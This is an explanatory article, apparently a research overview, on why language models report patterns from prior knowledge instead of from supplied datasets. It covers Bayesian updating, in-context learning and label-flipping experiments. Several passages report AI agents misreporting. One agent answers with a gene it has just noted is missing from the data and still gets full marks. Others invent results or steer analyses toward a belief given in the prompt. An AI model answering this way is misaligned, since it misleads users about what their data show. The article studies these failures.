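# Why large language models fall back on prior knowledge when asked to find patterns in a dataset

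## What it means for a model to find a pattern in data

People now routinely ask large language models, which are programs that predict text, to find patterns in datasets. In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, Kucharski gave Microsoft's assistant Copilot a survey file whose "UK" and "US" answers were copies of the same 2,000 texts. Copilot described in detail how the two countries differ, though no difference in the file could have produced that description.

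### Weights and context

Training starts from a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the algorithm tries to make this quantity small:

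$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The weights come to encode facts as a by-product of learning to predict text, because a model that encodes that Paris is the capital of France will predict texts about France better. Training logs in *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) show this knowledge building up. Its models correctly answered about 27% of the questions in a trivia test after 125 billion tokens of training and 46 to 48% after 500 billion.

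Developers usually add further training stages. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical sequence for a model that reads documents. The developers took a model that had already undergone large-scale pretraining, trained it on example tasks with the same next-token objective, and then applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. In this case, the reward was one that a program can verify.

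*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) uses the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model's weights hold after training. This knowledge gives the model a prior on almost any question, meaning an answer it would produce, or a probability it would put on each answer, before it receives any data on that question.

The other ingredient is the context, which is all the text the model is given for a task, including the question, any instructions, and the dataset or the part of it that fits. Reading the context doesn't change the model's weights. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) describes how the model turns the text into activations, temporary internal values that stay available while it writes its answer. The context can still drastically change what the model does.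 A few worked examples, or demonstrations, are often enough for it to learn a new task, an ability known as in-context learning. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of ways to enrich a model's context, traces this finding to work by Brown and colleagues in 2020.

A model's weights and context together shape the probability distribution for every token of its answer. The output doesn't show whether a phrase came from row 312 of the dataset or from a magazine article about the British in the training data. When the two sources disagree, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. These conflicts are useful because they are the cases where an observer can tell which source the answer followed.

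### What counts as a feature

Extracting a feature from a dataset means naming a property that separates groups, predicts an outcome or keeps recurring. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (Liu, Yu and He, 2024) covers the case of separating groups, using examples labeled positive or negative. A hypothesis is a sentence in ordinary language that lets a reader assign any new example to one of the two classes. One of the paper's datasets holds 800 genuine and 800 fictitious reviews of Chicago hotels, so a hypothesis might be that genuine reviews give more concrete detail about the room. A hypothesis's score depends on how many unseen examples it sorts correctly.

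Liu and colleagues also note that a hypothesis can come from either the pairing of examples and labels in the demonstrations or the model's prior about the task. A task description alone is enough to elicit that prior. A model trained on a lot of text about fake reviews can guess how they differ from real ones without seeing any examples. A good score on unseen reviews therefore shows that the hypothesis is useful, but not whether the model found it in the examples.

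Questions about prediction and recurrence have the same ambiguity. A regression coefficient can show whether heavy viewers of television news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology, and counting can show which complaint is most common in a set of customer messages. But a model with broad prior knowledge could give a plausible answer to either question without looking at the data.

### How the data reach the model

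The simplest way to have a model find a pattern in a dataset is to paste the rows into its context. The model then has to find the relevant rows, judge each one, and combine the judgements into a total or a comparison. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this with texts that are easy to classify one at a time. Most of the 2025 models tested scored below 50% once the input reached 128,000 tokens. Supplying the correct label for every item raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The main difficulty was therefore in finding the relevant items and combining the judgements, rather than in judging each item.

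Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models an even simpler task, counting identical symbols. Every model with a measurable limit lost the exact count at some length. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, and letting models reason at length before answering did not change the median. This is a hard test because identical items have no distinguishing features that a model could use in a running note. Models kept track of running values much further when each value had a name they could write down and find again. Survey rows may be easier to count because they at least differ from one another, but a file of several thousand rows still requires a lot of counting.

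*Oolong* draws its mix of labels at random, so guessing the usual proportions does not help. Its scores therefore measure how hard the reading and counting are when prior knowledge is mostly of no use. Real datasets lack this safeguard, so a model that has lost track of 4,000 survey answers can still write a fluent paragraph about national character without counting them.

When a model reads a chart image, somebody has already aggregated the data and done most of the counting, so the task depends mainly on vision. According to *Chartography* (2026), a benchmark of professional charts, models tend to recognise what a chart shows and which curve matters, but then make mistakes when matching the answer to a position on the axis. The models in that study scored below 50%, compared with 80 to 90% on older academic chart tests. Newer models do better on the same benchmark, with Gemini 4 Argon at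 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 71% on the leaderboard that also lists Surge AI's *DAYJOB*.

The third route is to have an agent, a language model working in steps with tools, analyse a file by writing and running code. If the code is right, the counts will be too. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) compares approaches on *Oolong* questions, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Reading the whole text scored 59%, and a coding agent that searched the text with matching rules scored 72%. An agent that passed the entries to copies of itself, so that a model read each entry or small batch, scored 81%. Numbers in a spreadsheet don't need to be read this way, but real workbooks remain difficult. The best score Surge AI lists on a test of following evidence across professional spreadsheets is 38.3%.

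To analyze data with code, an agent has to decide which rows to drop, how to define a variable, what to control for and which model to fit. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 such analyses on three datasets, fixing the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate each time. On the television-news question, the runs that passed an automated audit differed even in the direction of the effect they found.

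An agent's expectations can influence these choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a short paragraph expressing a belief for or against immigration, then gave them all the same survey data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and picked one to report. The two groups' estimates were nearly identical at first but diverged over ten rounds, and the choice of which model to report widened the gap. A smaller gap appeared even when the experimenters shuffled the data so that immigration and welfare attitudes were unrelated. The prompt supplied the belief, so the experiment does not measure parametric knowledge, but it does show that an agent can run real code on real data and still reach the conclusion it already favoured.

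### Correct answers and grounded answers

Data grounding means that an answer depends on the supplied data and would change if the relevant data changed. In an invented example, a small table lists how long six students said they slept before a test and what they scored, and the question is whether the long or short sleepers scored higher.

| Student | Hours of sleep | Score, original file | Score, edited file |
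|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 82 | 64 |
| B | 8 | 78 | 70 |
| C | 9 | 80 | 67 |
| D | 5 | 64 | 82 |
| E | 4 | 70 | 78 |
| F | 5 | 67 | 80 |

In the original file, the long sleepers average 80 and the short sleepers 67. A model that computes the averages and a model that ignores the scores and repeats common beliefs about sleep both correctly answer "long sleepers". Their explanations may well be identical too, because the second model can write that it compared the averages. Only the edited file, in which the two groups' scores are exchanged, distinguishes the models, because the first changes its answer to "short sleepers" and the second still answers "long sleepers".

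*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) turns this into a definition based on three kinds of edit to the data. Shuffling the rows should not change the answer, reversing the evidence should reverse it, and deleting the evidence should either change it or produce a statement that the data are insufficient. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, Zhang and Li compare the change after each edit with the change between two runs on the same file. They also formally prove that no method of grading a single run can establish whether its answer was grounded in the data.

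An agent issues a command $u_i$, the computer executes it on the data $E$ and returns an observation $o_i$, and after some steps the agent writes its answer. The data can influence the answer only through those observations, and an agent may print the right numbers and then write a conclusion that ignores them. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels), from a dataset and then asked an agent which gene identifies those cells. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". This answer received full marks on the benchmark.

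Some researchers instead classify an answer by its content. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) counts any part of an answer that the input entails as contextual knowledge and the rest as parametric knowledge. This definition is easy to apply and would catch invented national differences. But it fails on the sleep table, because "long sleepers scored higher" follows from the original file, so it would count the remembered answer as contextual. The counterfactual definition takes more work, since somebody has to edit the data and run the model again, but it classifies this case correctly.

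Grounding also has separate parts, such as computing a total from the rows of a spreadsheet and basing a decision on that total. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that when a supplied total was replaced with a false one, the decision changed to match it in 93% of tasks for one model and in all of them for another. When models had to work from the full records, they solved only 28.7% and 43.1% of such tasks. Models use a number stated plainly in the context, at least when they have no strong view about it, but they are worse at computing that number from the rows.

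### Neighbouring errors, and knowledge that belongs

Falling back on prior knowledge is easy to confuse with invention. Bertran and colleagues saw both in pilot runs: some agents wrote confident reports with made-up results, and others recalled the published findings of a well-known study of football referees without analysing the file. Neither kind of answer comes from the data, but a recalled one may be true, which makes it harder to catch. Copilot's behaviour may also be partly invention, since Frailey still got differences after replacing the country names with neutral labels (*Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, 2026).

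Misreading a number is different from falling back on prior knowledge. A model that reads a bar of 40 as 45 would still read a taller bar as a higher number, so its answer depends on the data even though it is inaccurate. The two are harder to tell apart when the misreadings lean in one direction. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) found that models copying values out of charts tend to repeat values or assume smoother trends than the chart has, and suggests expectations from pretraining as a likely cause.

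An answer can also be grounded in the data and still be worthless. Frailey had Claude generate 1,000 distinct survey responses, assigned them to countries at random, and asked for an analysis. Claude reported differences between countries that it called "real but moderate". The differences were in the file, but they were noise from the random assignment. Grounding rules out one kind of error, but telling a meaningful pattern from noise also takes statistical judgement.

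The task often requires background knowledge. Some *Oolong* questions concern transcripts of the game Dungeons & Dragons, and one asks how many cantrips the players cast. To answer it, a model must know which spells are cantrips, which the transcript may never explain, but it must get the count from the transcript. It is also acceptable to doubt a file. An analyst who finds short sleepers far ahead might suspect that someone swapped two columns, and would be right to mention it. But it is wrong to report the expected result as though the file contained it. Zhang and Li's measure likewise carries no penalty for prior knowledge as long as the answer still responds to the evidence.

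Experimenters can test in several ways whether a model's answer comes from the data or from prior knowledge, and each way answers a somewhat different question. Some results also go out of date faster than others. For instance, Couch and Altman (2026), in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, saw a large improvement on charts with surprising trends within a couple of months of model releases.

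| What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Flips or scrambles the labels of the demonstrations | Does the model learn the pairing in the examples, or keep the usual meaning of the labels? |
| Withholds the data and asks anyway | How much of the answer was available without the data? |
| Replaces meaningful names with codes | Do the names carry the answer, or do the values? |
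| Supplies text that contradicts the model's memory | Which source wins a direct conflict, and what happens inside the network? |
| Draws a chart with an unexpected trend | Does the description follow the picture or the expectation? |
| Puts different group names on identical data | Does the model report differences that cannot exist? |
| Withdraws or reverses the evidence in an agent's files | Does this particular correct answer depend on the data? |

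## Theory: how prior belief and data should combine, and why a model may misweigh them

A model can only lean too heavily on its prior if there is some right amount to lean on it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, supplies that standard. Siddiqui, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating LLMs’ Capabilities as Functional Approximators*, write it for patterns in data as

$$p(f \mid D) \propto p(D \mid f)\, p(f)$$

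Here $f$ is a candidate pattern and $D$ is the dataset. The prior $p(f)$ is the probability of the pattern before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood $p(D \mid f)$ is the probability of the data if the pattern holds. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all candidates add up to 1, gives the posterior $p(f \mid D)$, the probability of the pattern given the data.

Siddiqui and colleagues treat a language model's prior as a posterior, because it comes from an earlier update on web text during training. In their example, someone who knows that a few recorded positions are those of a cannonball will expect a curve, and will usually be right, even if a straight line fits those positions well.

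When we compare two patterns, the rescaling cancels out, so the odds between them after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

### Four numbers ending in 3

In the number game, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, a computer program produces whole numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule, and the player judges which other numbers it would produce. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues gave the game to language models in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025). In one of their examples, the program produces 93, 43, 83 and 53. Two of the 33 rules they consider, "odd" and "ends in 3", fit these numbers.

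Suppose the program picks at random from the numbers that obey its rule. There are 50 odd numbers in the range, so under "odd" each number shown had a probability of 1/50. Only 10 numbers end in 3, so under that rule the probability was 1/10. Four numbers shown are therefore $(50/10)^4 = 625$ times more likely under "ends in 3" than under "odd". Suppose also that a player initially thinks "odd" is 20 times more likely than "ends in 3", because it is the more natural rule.

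| Numbers seen | Likelihood ratio for "ends in 3" | Odds after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 to 1 for "odd" |
| 2 | 25 | 1.25 to 1 for "ends in 3" |
| 3 | 125 | 6.25 to 1 for "ends in 3" |
| 4 | 625 | about 31 to 1 for "ends in 3" |

The player finds the probability that the program would also produce 71 by adding up the posterior probabilities of the rules that allow it. Only "odd" does, so the probability is about 3%.

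The calculation depends on how the numbers arose. If a player had chosen the four numbers and the program had only confirmed that they fit, that confirmation would have been certain under both rules. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and the prior would not change. Real data files often don't record how the rows were selected.

In $p(D \mid f)^a\, p(f)^b$, the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how heavily a reasoner weighs the data and the prior. Both equal 1 under Bayes' rule. If $a$ is 1/4, four numbers count as one, the 625 shrinks to 5, and the player still favours "odd" by 4 to 1. But a player who weighs the data correctly and started at 2,500 to 1 for "odd" also ends at 4 to 1. A fifth number ending in 3 would distinguish the two players, because it divides the second player's odds for "odd" by 5, enough to change the answer, and the first player's by only about 1.5.

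GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did poorly at this when it had to answer yes or no immediately. Given one or two numbers, it favoured the narrower rule about as often as random answers did, and it improved only marginally with three or four. People playing the same game move strongly towards the narrower rule as they see more numbers. GPT-4o could do the necessary arithmetic, averaging 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect when asked directly about properties such as "ends in 3" or "divisible by 7". When Padmanabhan and colleagues listed those properties, which were the candidate rules, in the prompt, its answers closely matched people's. Two worked examples showing the reasoning from a rule to an answer had a similar effect. The smaller models benefited less consistently.

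GPT-4o's trouble, then, was in considering the candidate rules. This matters for datasets because Bayes' rule only compares the patterns under consideration. If the familiar explanation is the only candidate, no amount of data will lower its probability. Models that reason at length may list candidates without help, so GPT-4o's immediate answers are weak evidence about them.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

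None of this requires a language model to calculate with Bayes' rule. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that next-token training can produce the same behaviour anyway. In their account each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs what tends to follow what. A short biography, for instance, goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that works out the concept from the opening sentences will predict the rest better, so training rewards doing so. Given a prompt that states Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", the model infers the same concept and continues with "Polish". In symbols,

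$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The second factor is a posterior over concepts, and the demonstrations shift it just as numbers ending in 3 shift the odds between rules. With $n$ demonstrations, a wrong concept's weight relative to the right one is roughly $e^{n r}$, where $r$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If $r$ is negative, that weight shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. Prompts differ from the ordinary documents a model is trained on, since biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still becomes optimal as demonstrations accumulate, provided each one adds more information about the concept than the unusual transitions between demonstrations remove.

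The proof also assumes that the training data included the right concept. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but in-context learning failed on prompts built from concepts absent from the training data. If large models worked only this way, they could use a dataset to select a pattern learned in training but not to learn a new one.

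Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, therefore split in-context learning into task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from how the inputs and labels look, then answers from its prior. For example, a list of film reviews marked "positive" and "negative" is enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if the labels are on the wrong reviews. In task learning, the model learns which labels go with which inputs, including pairings it has never seen. Across 16 classification datasets, task recognition worked even in the smallest models and hardly improved with model size or more demonstrations, while task learning needed large models and kept improving with both. Most of the evidence for this split comes from experiments that scramble or flip the labels.

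Pan and colleagues concede that apparent learning might be an advanced kind of recognition, in which the model maps an unfamiliar pattern onto concepts from training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

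### Tests of the Bayesian account

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of Bayes' rule known as the martingale property. Their illustration is a drug trial with 100 patients and results from the first 50. A model could predict patient 51 directly. Or it could first make up results for the other missing patients and then predict patient 51 from the real and made-up results together. The made-up results contain no new information, so averaged over many repetitions the two predictions have to agree. Formally, for outcomes $Z$ whose order doesn't matter, and for every $k$,

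$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

The models included Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several generations of GPT. When given 50 yes-or-no outcomes and asked to generate 25 more, most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100 more, they often fell outside it. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on bell-curve data, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a medical task written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

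That is right for exact Bayesian inference, but the test is strict because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors compound over a long run. A 1% chance of error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that exact equivalence fails but argues that predictions can still stay close to a Bayesian reference. A bigger limitation for the question of fallback is that a violation shows that a model's predictions are incoherent, but not whether the model gave too much weight to the prior or to the data.

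Coin flips allow a more direct test, because the correct posterior is easy to compute. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested started out biased towards heads. Telling a model how often the coin lands on heads had little effect unless the model had been instruction-tuned. Showing it actual flips worked much better, and even three flips helped noticeably. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' updates are broadly Bayesian and that most of the error comes from poor priors.

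However, the updates they measured fit Bayes' rule well only if older flips lose weight, with each new flip multiplying the weight of everything before it by a factor $\gamma$. Ordinary Bayesian updating has $\gamma = 1$. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, a memory of about eight flips, and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version, a memory of about two. Forgetting was reasonable in this test because the coin's bias changed halfway through, but in a dataset with unordered rows it would discard most of the evidence. It would also weaken the prior. At $\gamma = 0.88$, the starting belief keeps only about 8% of its original weight after 20 flips, so this flaw makes a model too easily swayed by the latest rows.

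*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 100 flips of coins with fixed biases and found errors in both directions. After seeing $h$ heads in $t$ flips, a Bayesian with no initial leaning predicts heads on the next flip with probability $(1+h)/(2+t)$. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 1/2, while the larger models' estimates frequently overshot towards 0 or 1. In a second task, the models had to work out which of four types a film viewer belonged to from ratings of films with coded names. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the viewer's next rating.

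In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, a study closer to real data analysis, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose laboratory experiments in rounds, with results taken from seven existing datasets. A rational agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move next, because if it could, it would already have moved them. If its beliefs tend to swing away from where they started, the agent is overreacting to data, and if they tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, it is entrenched. The models overreacted on every dataset where the researchers could measure beliefs, with and without the chemical names. Their beliefs moved most after the first batch of results, which seems to have overwritten most of the prior. The belief estimates came partly from another language model reading the models' reasoning, but estimates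 based on the experiments they chose agreed with them.

This is strong evidence against the idea that models always cling to what they learned in training, but it comes from a setting where the results are a short list of measurements, each with a clear score, rather than thousands of survey answers that must be aggregated. Akke and colleagues note that earlier work found entrenchment when models reasoned repeatedly about familiar subjects without new data. Other recent studies also find resistance to contrary evidence. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests how models revise conclusions given exceptions, reports confirmation bias in nearly all of them. Its measure is sensitive to question order, though, and for one model the bias went from about zero to 0.26 when the experimenters reversed two questions. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026),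 models acting as jurors came close to Bayesian updating by default, but their verdicts depended on the order of the evidence, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule.

Reasoning and code remove much of the computational error. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein classes and experiments so that memorised facts could not help, then compared models' beliefs with the exact posterior. Without reasoning, the models violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more data points, and with code they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. However, the experimenters fixed the prior in advance. A model that can calculate the posterior in this setting may still go wrong when it uses its own prior and nobody has asked it to calculate.

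### Candidate causes of fallback

At least five faults could make a model report patterns from its prior knowledge instead of what the dataset contains. They need different remedies and imply different predictions about how the model will behave.

| Candidate cause | What should happen if it is the cause |
|---|---|
| A strong prior, fairly weighed | Enough further data reverse the answer, and each row counts for as much as it should |
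| A weak reading of the data | The model does badly even with few rows and neutral names |
| Names that cue a stock answer | Neutral names bring the answer back to the data, while extra rows under the old names change little |
| Difficulty aggregating over many rows | The answer follows the data in a short file, or when the prompt supplies the totals, and drifts back to the prior as the file grows |
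| Pressure to give a definite answer | The model answers even when the relevant data are missing, and does so less if "can't tell" earns credit |

Gupta and colleagues' reading of the coin flips supports a strong but fairly weighed prior. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) adds that the prior may count against complicated patterns in particular. It models the log-odds of a pattern as a starting value $b$, lower for more complex patterns, plus evidence that grows as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ with the length $N$ of the context. The $\gamma$ here is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, expresses diminishing returns. The model tips over to the pattern at

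$$N^* = (-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling the initial log-odds against a pattern quadruples the context needed to overcome them. A model could therefore need far more rows to accept a surprising and complicated pattern than a familiar one, even if it reads every row correctly.

There is also support for a weak reading of the data. Siddiqui and colleagues found GPT-4 relatively poor at patterns in raw numbers and much better at using background knowledge, in a comparison that belongs with the experiments on removed names. Pan and colleagues found that models leaned more on their priors when the task was harder. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, observed a simple kind of fallback inside the network. A single direction in a model's output layer encodes how common each token was in training, and each prediction has the form

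$$p(\text{token} \mid \text{context}) \propto p(\text{token frequency})^{\lambda} \times L(\text{token})$$

where $L$ carries the contribution of the context. The exponent $\lambda$ was high for vague prompts and fell as a coherent passage went on. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the passage's tokens, so length alone didn't lower it. Larger models and models with reasoning training generally had a lower $\lambda$. This prior concerns only word frequency, and nobody has shown that beliefs about nations or genes work the same way. But the behaviour is what one would expect of a model that falls back when it has extracted little from its context.

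Names can have effects that no sensible prior would justify. In Akke and colleagues' experiments, the protein name "TrpB" led GPT-5.4 to choose aromatic amino acids too often, even though they did worse on average. In one chemical dataset, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, a component of the catalyst. So a model can overreact to data in general and still hold on to a particular association. Replacing names with codes isn't enough to show whether a model misweighs its prior, because a model that can't tell what a column measures can't apply even a reasonable prior to it. Adding rows while keeping the names helps to show this, because enough data will outweigh a fairly weighed prior.

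The counting failures in the previous section make poor aggregation an obvious possible cause of errors with large files. It can also affect beliefs that a model revises a little at a time. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B played repeated games against an opponent whose strategy it had to infer. It updated its beliefs by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little in later ones.

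Pressure to answer is another possible explanation. A language model always produces a next token, however little evidence it has, and graders often reward a confident guess. The agent that named PECAM1 after its data had disappeared, and got full marks, fits this explanation. Motivated reasoning, where a preferred conclusion steers the analysis, can produce similar behavior. Comparing a model's answers on identical data under different names helps to detect it.

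The causes can also combine. Suppose a model loses count of 4,000 survey answers and forms only a vague impression of them. Its likelihoods are then nearly equal for every pattern, so it follows Bayes' rule correctly when it stays with its prior, and the error lies in how it read the data.

### When relying on a prior is reasonable

An analyst with no prior would be a bad one, because they would have no reason to suspect swapped columns or a freak sample. Akke and colleagues found that chemical background knowledge helped their models on average, by about as much as one extra batch of experiments, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit and the knowledge sometimes did harm. If a user wants to know what is most likely true, or which experiment to run next, the model should use everything it knows.

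The objection fails when the user wants to know what the dataset itself shows. That is a question about the likelihood, and an answer that includes the prior can mislead even if the model has applied Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose background knowledge favours explanation A by 20 to 1 and a new dataset favours B by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 1 for A, and the model reports them. A reader with the same background knowledge may take those odds as the evidence from the dataset alone. They would then multiply them by their own 20 to 1 and arrive at 80 to 1 for A, when the dataset should have lowered their odds to 4 to 1.

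The harm grows when people collect many studies. If ten independent datasets each favour B by 5 to 1, together they favour it by almost 10 million to 1, far more than enough to overturn the prior. But a model that analyses each dataset separately and reports its overall best guess each time will return A ten times. A related problem arises when a dataset was already in the training data, because it helped form the prior and would count twice.

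A useful report would therefore state the two quantities separately. For the four numbers, it would include the 625 to 1 ratio in favour of "ends in 3" and the model's prior belief that "odd" was the more likely rule. A reader with a different prior could still use the ratio.

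## Experiments that flip or scramble the example labels

The simplest way to make a dataset conflict with a model's prior is to change only the labels on the demonstrations. In an invented sentiment task, for example, the prompt contains a few film reviews, each followed by a label, and then a new review for the model to label. An experimenter can label the same demonstration reviews in four ways.

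| Review in the prompt | Correct | Random | Flipped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| I wanted my money back | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| The cast is superb | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| Two hours of boredom | negative | negative | positive | bar |

Suppose a model judges 80% of new reviews correctly when the example labels are correct. Its accuracy with the other labels depends on where its answers come from. The next table scores answers against the true sentiment, counting "foo" as positive and "bar" as negative.

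| Labels in the prompt | Accuracy if the model follows the demonstrations | Accuracy if it follows its prior |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 80% |
| Random | about 50% | 80% |
| Flipped | 20% | 80% |
| Meaningless | 80% | about 50% |

A model that fully follows the flipped labels falls to 20%, not 0%, because it still misreads one review in five, and reversing a misreading gives the true label. Some experimenters also flip the test labels. In that case, a high score means the model followed the flip.

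Random labels are the weakest of these tests because about half of them support the usual meaning and half support the reverse, so a reasoner who applies Bayes' rule keeps the prior. With flipped labels, every example supports the reverse. If a model classifies nine in ten reviews correctly, each flipped example multiplies by 9 the odds that the labels are swapped, and eight examples multiply them by about 43 million.

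Meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" serve as a control for flipped labels. If a model learns the meaningless labels but not the flipped ones, it can learn to pair inputs with new labels, so the familiar meanings of "positive" and "negative" must be interfering. If it fails at both, it may be bad at learning pairings in general.

### Results from 2022 and 2023

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label test on six models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They used up to 26 datasets and put 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

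Using only wrong labels also did surprisingly little harm. In three of four comparisons, the models kept 92 to 100% of the benefit of having demonstrations. In the fourth, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points.

Other changes to the demonstrations reduced performance more. Swapping the example sentences for unrelated text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 when the model had to generate the label. Min and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations mainly indicate what kind of text and what kind of answer to expect, and that the model learned how to match texts to answers during training. In the previous section's terms, this is task recognition without much task learning.

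A year later, *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023; cited in later work as Wei et al.) reported the main flipped-label experiment, which used 16 demonstrations per class on six two-way tasks. When every label was flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 against the original labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have fallen to 9.7% if the model had reversed all its answers. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy hardly changed, and even the largest GPT-3 model's fell only to the level of guessing. Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges as models grow.

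In the control, which replaced the real labels with "foo" and "bar", small models also lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters stayed near chance with these meaningless labels, and only the 540-billion-parameter model did well. A small model's failure to flip on a task like that is weak evidence about the strength of its prior, because the model couldn't learn the pairing even when its prior didn't conflict with the labels.

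The evidence about instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, is cleaner. Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version of PaLM. With meaningless labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points, so it was better at learning the pairings. Yet when all the labels were flipped, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, as it would have if it had followed the flipped labels. Instruction tuning seems to have improved both the learning of pairings and the use of the prior, but the use of the prior more. It need not prevent a model from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 did so and belongs to OpenAI's instruction-trained family.

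*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) disputed both earlier papers. Kossen and colleagues tested Llama and Falcon models with every number of demonstrations that would fit in the context, and recorded the probability of each label as well as the model's choice. A model's confidence in the right label can drop from 95% to 60% without changing its answer, and accuracy misses such drops. Measured by probability, random labels made predictions worse in almost every case where the model had been doing better than guessing. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues missed the effect because they looked only at accuracy, stopped at 16 demonstrations, used just one model above 20 billion parameters and included tasks on which models were barely above chance.

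To rule out memory, the researchers collected private messages between two of them and asked models which of the two had written each one. The answers could not have been in any training text. Every model but one beat chance, so models can learn a new pairing of inputs and labels from demonstrations.

The models did better than guessing on flipped labels, contrary to the claim that small models ignore flips. However, they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the model about the flip helped only at first. The models learned meaningless labels more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than flipped ones. When a prompt contained equal numbers of ordinary and flipped labels, the models favoured whichever kind came last, much as Gupta and colleagues' models favoured recent coin flips.

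Kossen and colleagues concluded that what a model learns about labels in pretraining has a lasting effect that demonstrations can't remove. However, they could only test this in the short contexts available in 2023.

### Training on meaningless labels

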